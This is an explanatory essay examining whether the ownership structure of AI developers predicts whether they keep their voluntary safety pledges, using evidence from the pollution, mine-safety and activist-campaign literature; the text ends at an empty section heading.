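# Does Ownership Predict Whether AI Developers Keep Their Voluntary Safety Commitments?

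## The promises, the promisers and their owners

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what they find and guard the models against theft. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, or pledge, if no law requires the company to make or keep it. The companies behind these pledges have very different owners. Stock-market investors own most of Microsoft and Amazon, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, venture funds financed France's Mistral, and the government of Abu Dhabi runs one developer outright. No large study has directly tested whether ownership predicts which AI developers keep their pledges, so an answer has to draw on research into other industries and on the record of a dozen or so AI firms.

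The question became pressing in 2026, when several leading developers went public. The Chinese developers Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired his AI start-up xAI early in the year and sold shares to the public in June, raising about $75 billion, according to Ruwitch's *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Its offering raised $81.3 billion and overtook SpaceX's as the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

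OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has stayed private. In June it confidentially filed draft listing papers with the US stock-market regulator, but said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Morningstar, *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a filing that year (Chen, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*). By December 1 the company had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). The American listings so far provide limited evidence because, in early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks and SpaceX for less than six months.

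### What the developers promised

President Joe Biden's administration announced the first major set of pledges in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The signatories agreed to have staff and outside experts red-team their models, which means attacking them to learn how they fail and what harm they could enable. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also agreed to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

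The remaining four commitments concern public trust. The companies promised to mark AI-generated sound and images so that users can recognize them, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. They also promised to prioritize research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies intended all eight commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

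Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen were listed firms when they signed, and the other six (Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI) were private.

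Between the first two rounds, the White House changed which models the promises covered. Where a July commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version applied instead to models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. If a company releases its most powerful model yet, but that model is weaker than the best rival model, the July wording, read literally, requires no red-teaming or public report, while the September wording requires both. A July signatory and a September signatory could therefore both skip these steps for such a model, and only the September signatory would have broken its commitment.

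The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit that the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). This group is more varied than the White House one and includes Chinese start-ups, Korean conglomerates and two organizations from Abu Dhabi.

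The Seoul signatories mainly promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a developer should set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it will keep risk below them. The developer also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep risk below the thresholds.

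This promise could require a developer to give up a product. But each developer sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government and other trusted bodies "as appropriate", so a developer with lax thresholds can keep the promise without giving anything up. The terms on openness also give developers discretion. Developers may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

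Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, signed neither set of commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that both joined a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance.

### Who owns the developers

Ownership structure means who holds a company's shares and votes, and under what legal form. A listed firm, also called a public company, has shares that trade on a stock exchange. A venture-backed firm is unlisted and gets its money from funds that buy minority stakes in young companies, hoping to sell them at a profit to a buyer or on the stock market. Private equity funds buy control of established companies, often with borrowed money, and sell them within several years. No private equity fund owns any of the developers in the table below, though such funds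 feature prominently in research on other industries. In a state-owned firm, a government holds the controlling stake.

Under founder control, the founders have more votes than their financial stake would give them, usually because the company has issued two classes of shares with unequal votes. Such share structures are now common among technology firms. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology firms that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

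Legal form is a separate matter again. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that this duty could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount. OpenAI took the same legal form for its commercial business in October 2025, but under a nonprofit parent. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the business yet can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power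 to Stop an AI Company?*

The table shows the main developers as of December 2026, except Mistral and DeepSeek, which it shows as of the end of 2025. The rows for Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are based mainly on the filing and news reports cited above. The other rows are general background, without a current filing to support each entry.

| Developer | Main owners | Listing status | Who controls the votes | Legal form |
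|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (parent: Alphabet) | Public investors, founders | Listed 2004 | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through extra-vote shares | US for-profit corporation |
| Microsoft | Public investors | Listed 1986 | Shareholders at large, one vote a share | US for-profit corporation |
| Meta | Public investors, Mark Zuckerberg | Listed 2012 | Zuckerberg, through extra-vote shares | US for-profit corporation |
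| Amazon | Public investors, Jeff Bezos | Listed 1997 | Shareholders at large, one vote a share | US for-profit corporation |
| Anthropic | Founders, business partners including Amazon and Google, public investors | Listed November 19, 2026 | Seven co-founders hold 50.1%; a separate trust elects most of the board | US public benefit corporation |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (26%), Microsoft, other investors | Unlisted | The foundation appoints and removes all directors | US public benefit corporation under a nonprofit |
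| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk, public investors | Listed June 12, 2026 | Musk, with roughly 85% | US for-profit corporation |
| Mistral | Founders, venture funds, the chip-equipment maker ASML | Unlisted | Not confirmed | French private company |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng and associates | Unlisted | Liang | Chinese private company |
| Alibaba | Public investors | Listed in New York 2014, Hong Kong 2019 | A partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Cayman Islands company |
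| Z.ai | Founders, venture and state funds, public investors | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | Not confirmed | Chinese joint-stock company |
| MiniMax | Founders, venture and corporate investors, public investors | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 | Not confirmed | Cayman Islands company |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Government of Abu Dhabi | No shares to list | Government of Abu Dhabi | State research institute |

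Nine of the thirteen developers are listed, but their outside shareholders differ in voting power. They could in principle outvote management at Microsoft and Amazon, but not at Google, Meta, Anthropic or SpaceX. Comparing listed with unlisted developers is therefore a poor test of whether answering to outside shareholders makes a company keep its promises. The categories also overlap. Anthropic, for example, is listed, founder-controlled and a public benefit corporation. With so few companies, almost every developer has a different combination of these traits.

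Changes in ownership complicate the sorting further. Anthropic was a venture-backed firm when it made both sets of promises. Zhipu and xAI were private when they signed in Seoul, as was MiniMax when it signed nine months later. All four now trade on an exchange or belong to a company that does, but what they did about their pledges up to the end of 2025 is evidence about private firms.

### Four meanings of honoring a pledge

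A company can honor a safety pledge in at least four senses. It can sign the pledge, publish what it promised to publish, do what it promised to do, or leave the pledge unchanged afterward.

Governments release the names of signatories, so anyone can check whether a company signed. But a signature is weak evidence of intent, and the absence of one is even weaker evidence. The White House chose which companies to invite, and all seven in its first round were American, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted. Mistral's absence from that round is therefore not evidence about its owners.

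Publication is nearly as easy to check. According to an undated version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, six Seoul signatories had published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two others had gone only partway. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without issuing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. These eight cases cannot separate the effect of ownership from that of country or size. None of the six was listed when it signed, but five are based outside the United States, and IBM and Samsung are large as well as listed. Publication has also been a weaker test of voluntary compliance since January 1, 2026, when a California law began to require large frontier developers to publish a framework and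 follow it, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

Conduct is much harder to observe. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring its commitments, and according to Wang and colleagues, only the sixth, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything about what they did, so a company may keep the others without leaving public evidence. When these researchers scored the signatories on the companies' own disclosures, eleven of the sixteen received zero for protecting model weights, which could reflect neglect or ordinary secrecy about security. Outsiders tend to learn about conduct only when someone who was promised something discloses whether they received it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access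 to unreleased models that they had agreed to at an earlier summit. That shortfall came to light because a government was waiting for the access, but nobody outside a company is waiting in the same way for its program against insider threats.

Anyone who keeps old copies of a published framework can also see later changes, but judging those changes is difficult. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. A developer that raises a risk threshold and publishes its reasons has kept to the letter of that agreement, but anyone who relied on the old threshold has lost the protection it offered. A strict reader will count such a change as a broken promise and a lenient one will not, so they may rank the same companies differently.

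A developer can do well on one measure and badly on another. IBM signed in Seoul but, according to METR, did not publish the framework it had promised. DeepSeek has neither signed nor published a framework. Yet according to Zhang and colleagues, it has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, without releasing the results. DeepSeek may therefore have done part of what the Seoul text asks of signatories.

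The gap between what companies publish and what they do matters more in a study of ownership. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had released, and they acknowledge that this gives companies control over their own scores. Listed firms have legal and investor-relations departments that produce public documents, which a young private company may lack. If listing makes a company publish more without changing how it behaves, listed firms will appear to keep more of their promises in any study based on published documents.

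## How outside pressure reaches a firm's decisions

A developer that promises to test a model before release may later find that the tests would delay the release. If the firm cares only about money, it will keep the promise when the expected loss from breaking it, qL, exceeds the cost of keeping it, K. Here q is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L is the loss they can then inflict.

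Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of noticing if it skips the tests. Keeping the promise pays only if exposure would cost more than $500 million, which is 0.5% of the value of a $100 billion company. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $500 million loss five years away is worth about $310 million today, so the firm would skip the tests. A change of owner could alter any of these quantities, as well as who makes the decision and how much of the cost that person bears.

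The economist David Baron named this kind of pressure "private politics". In Baron's (2001) *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, activists try to change a firm's practices directly, and their influence comes from the possibility that the public will support them. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) turns the idea into a formal model of a campaign. An activist makes a demand, offers a reward for meeting it (such as public praise) and threatens harm for refusing (such as a boycott). The firm gives in only if the reward and the harm together at least equal the profit it would lose by conceding.

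The activist in that model already knows what the firm is doing. But for a safety promise that leaves no public trace, such as guarding against insider theft, q is close to zero, and even a very large L may not stop the firm from breaking it.

### The channels of pressure

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure, but most boycotts barely affect sales. In *Do Boycotts Work?*, published by Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, Northwestern management professor Brayden King says this is because consumers buy out of habit and the people who join a boycott may never have bought the product. Soule (2021) cites two exceptions in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*: a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras.

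A change of owner probably has little effect on consumer pressure, since shoppers know a firm's brand better than they know its shareholders. Whether the firm sells to the public matters more. Campaigners can reach a firm that sells to other businesses, but they have to go through its customers. Baron and Diermeier describe how the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests. It first put pressure on Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, which had brands to protect. After all three agreed to stop selling old-growth products, Boise Cascade gave in. By analogy, campaigners could put pressure directly on a developer with a popular chatbot, as they did with Home Depot, but would probably have to go through the customers of a developer that mainly supplies other companies, as they did with Boise Cascade.

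Employees can discover breaches that no customer would see, so they mainly affect q. They can also harm a firm by leaving, and Baron and Diermeier count campaigns that discourage students from joining a firm among the harms activists can inflict. King (2021), in a presentation also titled *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, credits employee activism with starting the spread of benefits for same-sex partners. Ownership could influence employees through their pay. Staff at a young private company often hold shares that they cannot easily sell, so exposing a breach may destroy their own savings. After a listing, they can sell their shares and speak more freely, but they also see scandals reflected in the share price. Neither effect has been measured for AI developers.

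Investors in a listed firm can react within days. In King and Soule's (2007) *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, the average protest lowered the target's share price by 0.4% to 1.0%, mostly on the day itself and the day after, according to BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*. King later found that shares fell by an average of half a percent when activists announced a boycott, and by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, the Kellogg School of Management reported. A half-percent fall would just equal the cost of keeping the promise in the example above. A private company has no daily share price, so its investors may not see the damage until it next raises money. But they are few and often sit on the board, where they may learn of a breach that never becomes public.

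How a firm's share price responds to misconduct depends on who is harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied what happened when British financial regulators announced penalties. The reputational loss was almost nine times the fine on average, but only misconduct that hurt people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors, produced such a loss. When the misconduct hurt third parties, the share price if anything rose slightly. If AI investors behave similarly, they will punish a developer that leaks its customers' data much more than one that skips testing whether its model can help people make biological weapons, which mainly endangers third parties.

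Shareholders can also press for changes directly. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, used plant-level records of individual chemicals and found that firms targeted by activist investors cut their production-related emissions. Air quality near those plants also improved, so the firms had done more than issue statements. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2012), in *Active Ownership*, studied cases in which investors asked listed American firms to change their social, environmental or governance practices. The investors were more likely to succeed when the firm was concerned about its reputation. Over the year after first contact, share prices rose 4.4% more than expected where the investors succeeded and showed no unusual change where they failed.

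Campaigners who own no shares can try to turn shareholders against management. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (Selmani Herab, 2025) links advocacy groups' campaigns to adverse outcomes for executives and to dissenting shareholder votes. Such groups can plan their campaigns around a listed firm's annual meeting, whereas a private firm's owners can settle the matter among themselves.

Journalists and campaigners make it more likely that a broken commitment is discovered, and they increase the damage that follows. They can read a listed company's regular financial filings, but a famous private company can attract just as much coverage. King and Soule found that protests hurt share prices much more at companies that normally received little media coverage. A little-known developer may be less likely to face a campaign but may suffer more if one occurs.

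Government buyers may react to controversy around a firm because officials do not want to be associated with it. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarizes research on how boycotts affect companies' relations with politicians, as measured by returned campaign donations, invitations to testify before Congress and government contracts. Politicians returned a significantly larger share of a firm's donations after a boycott. For a developer with large public contracts, official disapproval could cost more than a consumer boycott, though perhaps only when a contract comes up for renewal. The loss would be the same for a listed developer as for a private one, but a state-owned developer is in a different position because the government that might punish a breach also owns the firm.

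### Which firms campaigners target and which give in

Campaigns are expensive, so activists choose their targets carefully. The Rainforest Action Network expected each of its campaigns to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, according to Baron and Diermeier. In their model, the best target is a firm that is cheap to harm and likely to give in, on an issue the activist cares about. The network picked Ford for its climate campaign, even though General Motors had shown more opposition to climate measures. Ford had one prominent brand and the lowest average fuel economy of the American carmakers, and its chairman, Bill Ford, had supported environmental causes.

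Firms that are more likely to give in therefore attract more pressure. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the harm an activist threatens is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the firm will give in. Raising p from 50% to 80% quadruples the threatened harm. So a developer that advertises its concern for safety may face more demands to live up to it than an indifferent rival, regardless of who owns either firm.

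Data on real campaigns suggest that activists tend to target large, visible firms. *Shareholder Activism on Climate Change* (Diaz-Rainey, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) examined 944 climate proposals that shareholders submitted to 343 American firms between 2009 and 2022, and found that activists favored larger and more carbon-intensive firms. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox) describes the typical target as large, visible and consumer-facing. *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (Lenox and Eesley, 2009) used American environmental campaigns from 1988 to 2003 to test two linked questions, which firms activists target and how those firms respond.

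Most targeted firms do not give in. According to King, 25% of boycotts that receive national media attention succeed. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), King found that firms boycotted between 1990 and 2005 were more likely to concede when media attention was high, and that the effect was stronger if the firm's reputation had recently declined. Success also depended on the product in earlier research cited by Baron and Diermeier, where the animal-rights group PETA's campaigns against animal testing succeeded with cosmetics firms but failed with pharmaceutical companies.

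Who is campaigning also affects the outcome. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) compiled more than 600 actions by groups with no direct business tie to the firm, and argued that success depends on the combination of group, request and target. Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* reports that firms respond more often to wealthier groups and to requests the public considers legitimate. Firms are also more likely to agree when a group targets several companies together, possibly because a firm that concedes alone takes on a cost its rivals avoid. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call two rival banks and urge them to do the same.

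*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011) provides the most detailed evidence on what makes a firm vulnerable. It examines 133 boycotts, with 189 corporate targets, found in five national newspapers between 1990 and 2005. King compared each firm's share price on the day of the announcement and the day after with the price predicted from its past performance, then counted later newspaper articles. Large firms had bigger falls in share price and more coverage. Firms with spare financial resources had smaller falls. A high place in *Fortune*'s ranking of admired companies protected the share price at first but attracted more coverage.

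King included only listed firms in that sample because measuring the damage required share prices. The study therefore explains why some listed firms are more vulnerable than others, but cannot show whether private firms are less vulnerable. If large firms are more likely to be listed, an observer could easily mistake the effect of size for an effect of listing.

A firm under pressure can also publicize its good works instead of conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts of listed firms and found that the targets made more public claims about their good works afterward. The increase was larger when the boycott received more media attention and when the firm had a better reputation. Similarly, a developer accused of breaking one safety promise might announce another. The number of pledges it has signed would then partly measure the pressure on it.

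### A model of what owners want

Campaigns affect owners from outside, but owners are also members of the public whom the firm may harm. Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem (2025), in *Firm Ownership and Pollution*, built a model on this fact. Suppose a firm can avoid a harm at cost C, and that avoiding it gives N people a total benefit B, divided equally. An owner with a share s of the firm loses sC through lower dividends or a lower share price, and gains B/N as a member of the public. The owner supports the measure only if B/N is greater than sC. Multiplying both sides by N and dividing by C gives the condition:

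B/C > sN

A measure benefits society as a whole whenever B/C is greater than 1. An owner with exactly 1/N of the firm supports exactly those measures, because sN then equals 1. Owners with a larger share will reject some worthwhile measures, while those with a smaller share will support some wasteful ones because other people pay most of the cost.

To see how much the size of a stake matters, take a $100 billion firm in a country of 100 million people. A safety measure would cost the firm $100 million and benefit the public by $1 billion, so B/C is 10 and each person would gain $10.

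| Owner | Share of firm (s) | Loss (sC) | Gain (B/N) | B/C must exceed (sN) | Supports the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver with $5,000 of shares | 0.000005% | $5 | $10 | 5 | Yes |
| Founder | 15% | $15 million | $10 | 15 million | No |
| Fund, acting as a single owner | 7% | $7 million | $10 | 7 million | No |
| Each of the fund's 10 million equal savers | 0.0000007% | $0.70 | $10 | 0.7 | Yes |

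The small saver would switch sides if they owned more than $10,000 of shares, so having many shareholders is not enough if wealthy ones own most of the stock. The fund's position depends on whether its managers consider the fund's total loss or what each saver would want. For this reason, van Benthem suggested pressuring pension funds in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Only about 30% of small shareholders vote their shares themselves.

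In the model, owners vote in proportion to their shares, and the firm does what the "weighted median" owner wants. This is the owner whose stake brings the total past 50% when stakes are added up from smallest to largest. Kwok and colleagues give the example of six owners with 7%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 33%. The first four hold 47% together, so the owner with 20% decides. If the largest owner sells six percentage points to the smallest, an owner with 15% decides, and the firm accepts more measures. If the six points go to the owner with 20% instead, that owner still decides but now holds 26%, and the firm accepts fewer.

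In this model, selling shares to people who owned none never makes the firm less willing to avoid harm. A stock-market listing that brings in new small investors should therefore help or make no difference. But the model assumes that votes match shares. Where founders together hold most of the votes, as at Anthropic, they can outvote any number of new small shareholders. The model also assumes that owners vote on each measure, whereas in practice managers make most safety decisions.

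### How well the model fits AI

Kwok and colleagues say their predictions probably apply less to carbon dioxide than to local air pollution. If the $1 billion benefit in the example were spread over 8 billion people, each would gain 12.5 cents, and the saver who stands to lose $5 would oppose the measure. Owners who live outside the affected area gain nothing. Some AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could reach the whole world, but the benefit to each person of preventing one need not be small. A measure worth $10 to every person on Earth would still win the small saver's support, and the founder would still oppose it.

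Owners may also care about more than money. The founder in the example would support the measure if a clear conscience, or a place in history, were worth about $15 million to them. That is a thousandth of the founder's $15 billion stake, so personal conviction could easily decide the matter. Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Firms*, tested whether owners' preferences affect carbon emissions at 3,769 firms in 35 countries. Firms whose controlling owners cared little about the environment emitted about 25% more than firms with dispersed ownership. Firms whose controlling owners cared a great deal emitted about the same as those with dispersed ownership. If this pattern carries over to AI safety, founder control creates a risk of worse conduct than a widely held firm would show, with little prospect of better conduct.

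Finally, a catastrophe could destroy the owner's wealth. Let V be the value of the firm, and suppose the measure reduces the chance of losing all of it by an amount d. An owner with share s then avoids an expected loss of sdV, and supports the measure if sdV + B/N is greater than sC. Dividing by s gives:

dV + B/(sN) > C

For the founder, the second term is close to zero, which leaves dV > C. The size of the stake doesn't affect this condition, because a larger owner bears more of the cost but also has more to lose. In the example, the founder would support the measure if it cut the chance of ruin by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 0.1% of $100 billion is the $100 million cost. This gives founders and large funds a financial reason to prevent disasters that would destroy the company, but not harms it would survive. That reason also depends on their beliefs about the risk, since a founder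 who thinks disaster is nearly impossible will put d close to zero.

A fund with shares in many companies may have still more to lose. Ye's *Internalizing Environmental Externalities* examined toxic releases in the United States from 1987 to 2019. Facilities that shared large institutional investors with neighboring firms tended to release fewer toxic chemicals than other facilities of the same parent company. Evidence from mergers between financial institutions suggests that the shared ownership caused the reduction. An index fund that owns part of an AI developer also owns shares in the banks, hospitals and power companies that an AI-enabled attack might damage, so it could favor safeguards that a founder with all their wealth in the developer would reject.

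### What listing could change

These mechanisms support three predictions about listing. The first is that a developer will keep more of its promises after it lists, especially those that outsiders can check. Public companies disclose more, bad news affects their share price at once, and securities law penalizes some misleading statements to investors. Listing may also give small savers a larger share of the firm, but this would add little if founders kept control of the votes.

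Listing on a stock exchange could also make developers less willing to keep promises that delay revenue, even as they continue to publish the reports that investors expect. The cost of delaying a model appears in the next quarterly results, while the damage from a skipped test may take years to appear or never come to light. Managers whose pay depends on this year's share price will give that later damage little weight. Comparisons of pollution by listed and private firms provide one test of these opposing predictions, though only in other industries.

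The third possibility is that listing makes little difference, because a firm's brand and customers determine the pressure it faces. King's results on size and media attention fit this view, as does the Rainforest Action Network's choice of Home Depot over Boise Cascade as a target, since both were listed at the time. If so, a famous private developer such as OpenAI should behave more like Google than like an obscure private start-up, and a listed developer with few consumer customers should find it easier to break its promises.

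## Listed against private firms in other industries

Listed firms in the United States appear to pollute more than similar private ones, the opposite of what we would expect if listing made firms more careful about the harm they cause. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, linked greenhouse-gas records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to companies' accounts for 2007 to 2016. After adjusting for industry, state, year, revenue, assets and debt, they found that independent private firms (those without a private equity owner) emitted 33% less than listed firms. In separate data on the largest emitters, which cover fewer industries, the gap was 72%.

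The result depends heavily on those adjustments. Before making them, Shive and Forster found that listed firms emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private firms, so they tried stricter comparisons. When they paired each private firm with the listed firm closest to it in assets within the same narrow industry, the private firms emitted less. For electric utilities they could measure output directly, and independent private utilities emitted roughly a fifth less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. About half of that difference disappeared when they accounted for the age of the generators, and in one version of the test the rest could have been due to chance.

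Independent private firms also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions and smaller penalties. This evidence is weaker because only the difference in court cases remained among the matched pairs.

The private firms in this study do not look much like founder-owned start-ups. In *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, Roddel reports that Shive describes the private utilities as generally cooperatives or other unconventional structures. A cooperative is owned by its customers, who each hold a tiny stake and live near the power plant. These owners are more like the small savers in Kwok and colleagues' model than like Elon Musk or Liang Wenfeng. Only about one in nine firms with emissions data was private, and large private firms and those with publicly traded debt were overrepresented because their accounts are easier to find.

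Among listed firms, those with more oversight emitted less. An extra ten percentage points of mutual-fund ownership was associated with about 10.5% lower emissions, and each additional board member with about 7% lower emissions. Shive and Forster could not tell whether the funds pressed companies to pollute less or bought shares in cleaner ones. Disclosure alone was not associated with lower emissions. Private firms that had to file annual reports with the US stock-market regulator emitted more than twice as much as those that did not, possibly because the firms that filed were mostly large energy producers.

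### When outsiders can see the pollution

Disclosure rules offer a more direct test of whether listed firms respond to public scrutiny. In 1995 the EPA added 243 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants must report their releases. *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed 38,086 plants over the next six years, comparing each plant with its own earlier record and adjusting for changes in production and employment.

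Reported releases of the new chemicals rose nearly twice as fast at plants with listed parents as at plants with private ones (0.125 versus 0.067 a year on the study's logarithmic scale). The gap remained when Doshi and colleagues looked only at releases into the air and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They describe the private firms' plants as improving faster, although average releases rose in both groups.

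The study has no unaffected comparison group, because every plant had to start reporting the new chemicals at once. Some of the increase may reflect more thorough reporting. The advantage of private ownership could also be partly due to location. Releases grew more slowly at plants in the same city as their headquarters, and the researchers tested location and ownership separately. If private firms tend to run plants near their headquarters, the two effects overlap.

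*Public versus Private Firms* (Sampson and Zhou, 2018) reports a more mixed result from US manufacturing data for 1980 to 2009. Plants that switched to listed ownership used energy less efficiently than privately owned plants and spent less on controlling pollution. Yet they had lower toxic emissions than other plants. Sampson and Zhou suggest that listed firms cut costs under pressure from investors, but reduce the pollution that appears in the EPA's register because of public opinion.

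This conflicts with what Doshi and colleagues found about toxic releases, though the two studies cover different periods and make different comparisons. If Sampson and Zhou are right, a listed firm will do better on what outsiders can look up and worse on spending they can't see. An AI developer that behaved this way would publish its test results on time but spend too little on protecting its model weights from theft.

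### Rare accidents and everyday injuries

Coal mines provide evidence on rare but severe harms, which are closer to the dangers that AI safety frameworks address. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied 4,257 American mines belonging to 1,411 owners, 68 of whom were listed at some point. They compared the same mine before and after a listed company bought it or its owner went public. This holds constant the geology, coal type and natural ventilation, which all affect how dangerous a mine is.

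After the change, safety violations that could lead to low-probability accidents rose by nearly 57%. Fatalities rose fourfold relative to the average for the whole sample. The researchers found no sign that listed owners took more of the risks most likely to cause an accident. Coal output per hour worked rose by 13.2%, worth about $3.2 million a year in extra profit at the average mine. Violations increased mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains.

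Gilje and Wittry offer two explanations. The first is that shareholders of a listed company cannot easily tell whether low profits are due to bad prices or bad management, so its managers may protect their results by taking risks that probably won't materialize. This fits the finding that the whole effect came in years when coal prices were falling. The second is that private owners had taken more care where they and their neighbors lived, which fits the finding that the effect appeared only at mines near the firm's headquarters.

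They also studied what happened when the federal mine-safety agency closed or moved its inspection offices. When inspectors ended up much farther from a mine, violations and productivity both rose at listed firms' mines but not at private firms' mines. The chance of discovery, q, mattered to listed owners, while private owners seemed to have other reasons to keep their mines safe.

This is probably the strongest evidence that listing can make conduct worse, but it comes from one industry. Many of the changes were purchases, and a buyer brings new managers and methods whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. More disclosure may limit the damage. Gilje and Wittry cite earlier work by Christensen and colleagues, who found that safety improved and productivity fell at listed companies' mines after a US law required the companies to include safety records in their financial reports.

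In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022), the finance scholar Claire Liang and co-authors studied a wider range of workplaces and reached the opposite conclusion, finding fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones. The raw difference is small, about 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed firms against 8.4 at private ones, according to the paper's online appendix. They attribute the lower rate to closer scrutiny of listed firms. Journalists paid more attention to safety problems at these firms, and regulators inspected them more often outside the normal schedule and fined them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones.

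Both studies may be right. Liang and co-authors counted injuries of every kind, which happen often enough for a reporter or inspector to notice a pattern. The risks that grew in the coal mines seldom led to an accident, so a manager could take them for years without visible consequences. Both studies also found that listed firms became less safe when someone stopped watching them. For AI, this suggests listing might reduce frequent, visible failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, without reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe.

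### Responding to share prices

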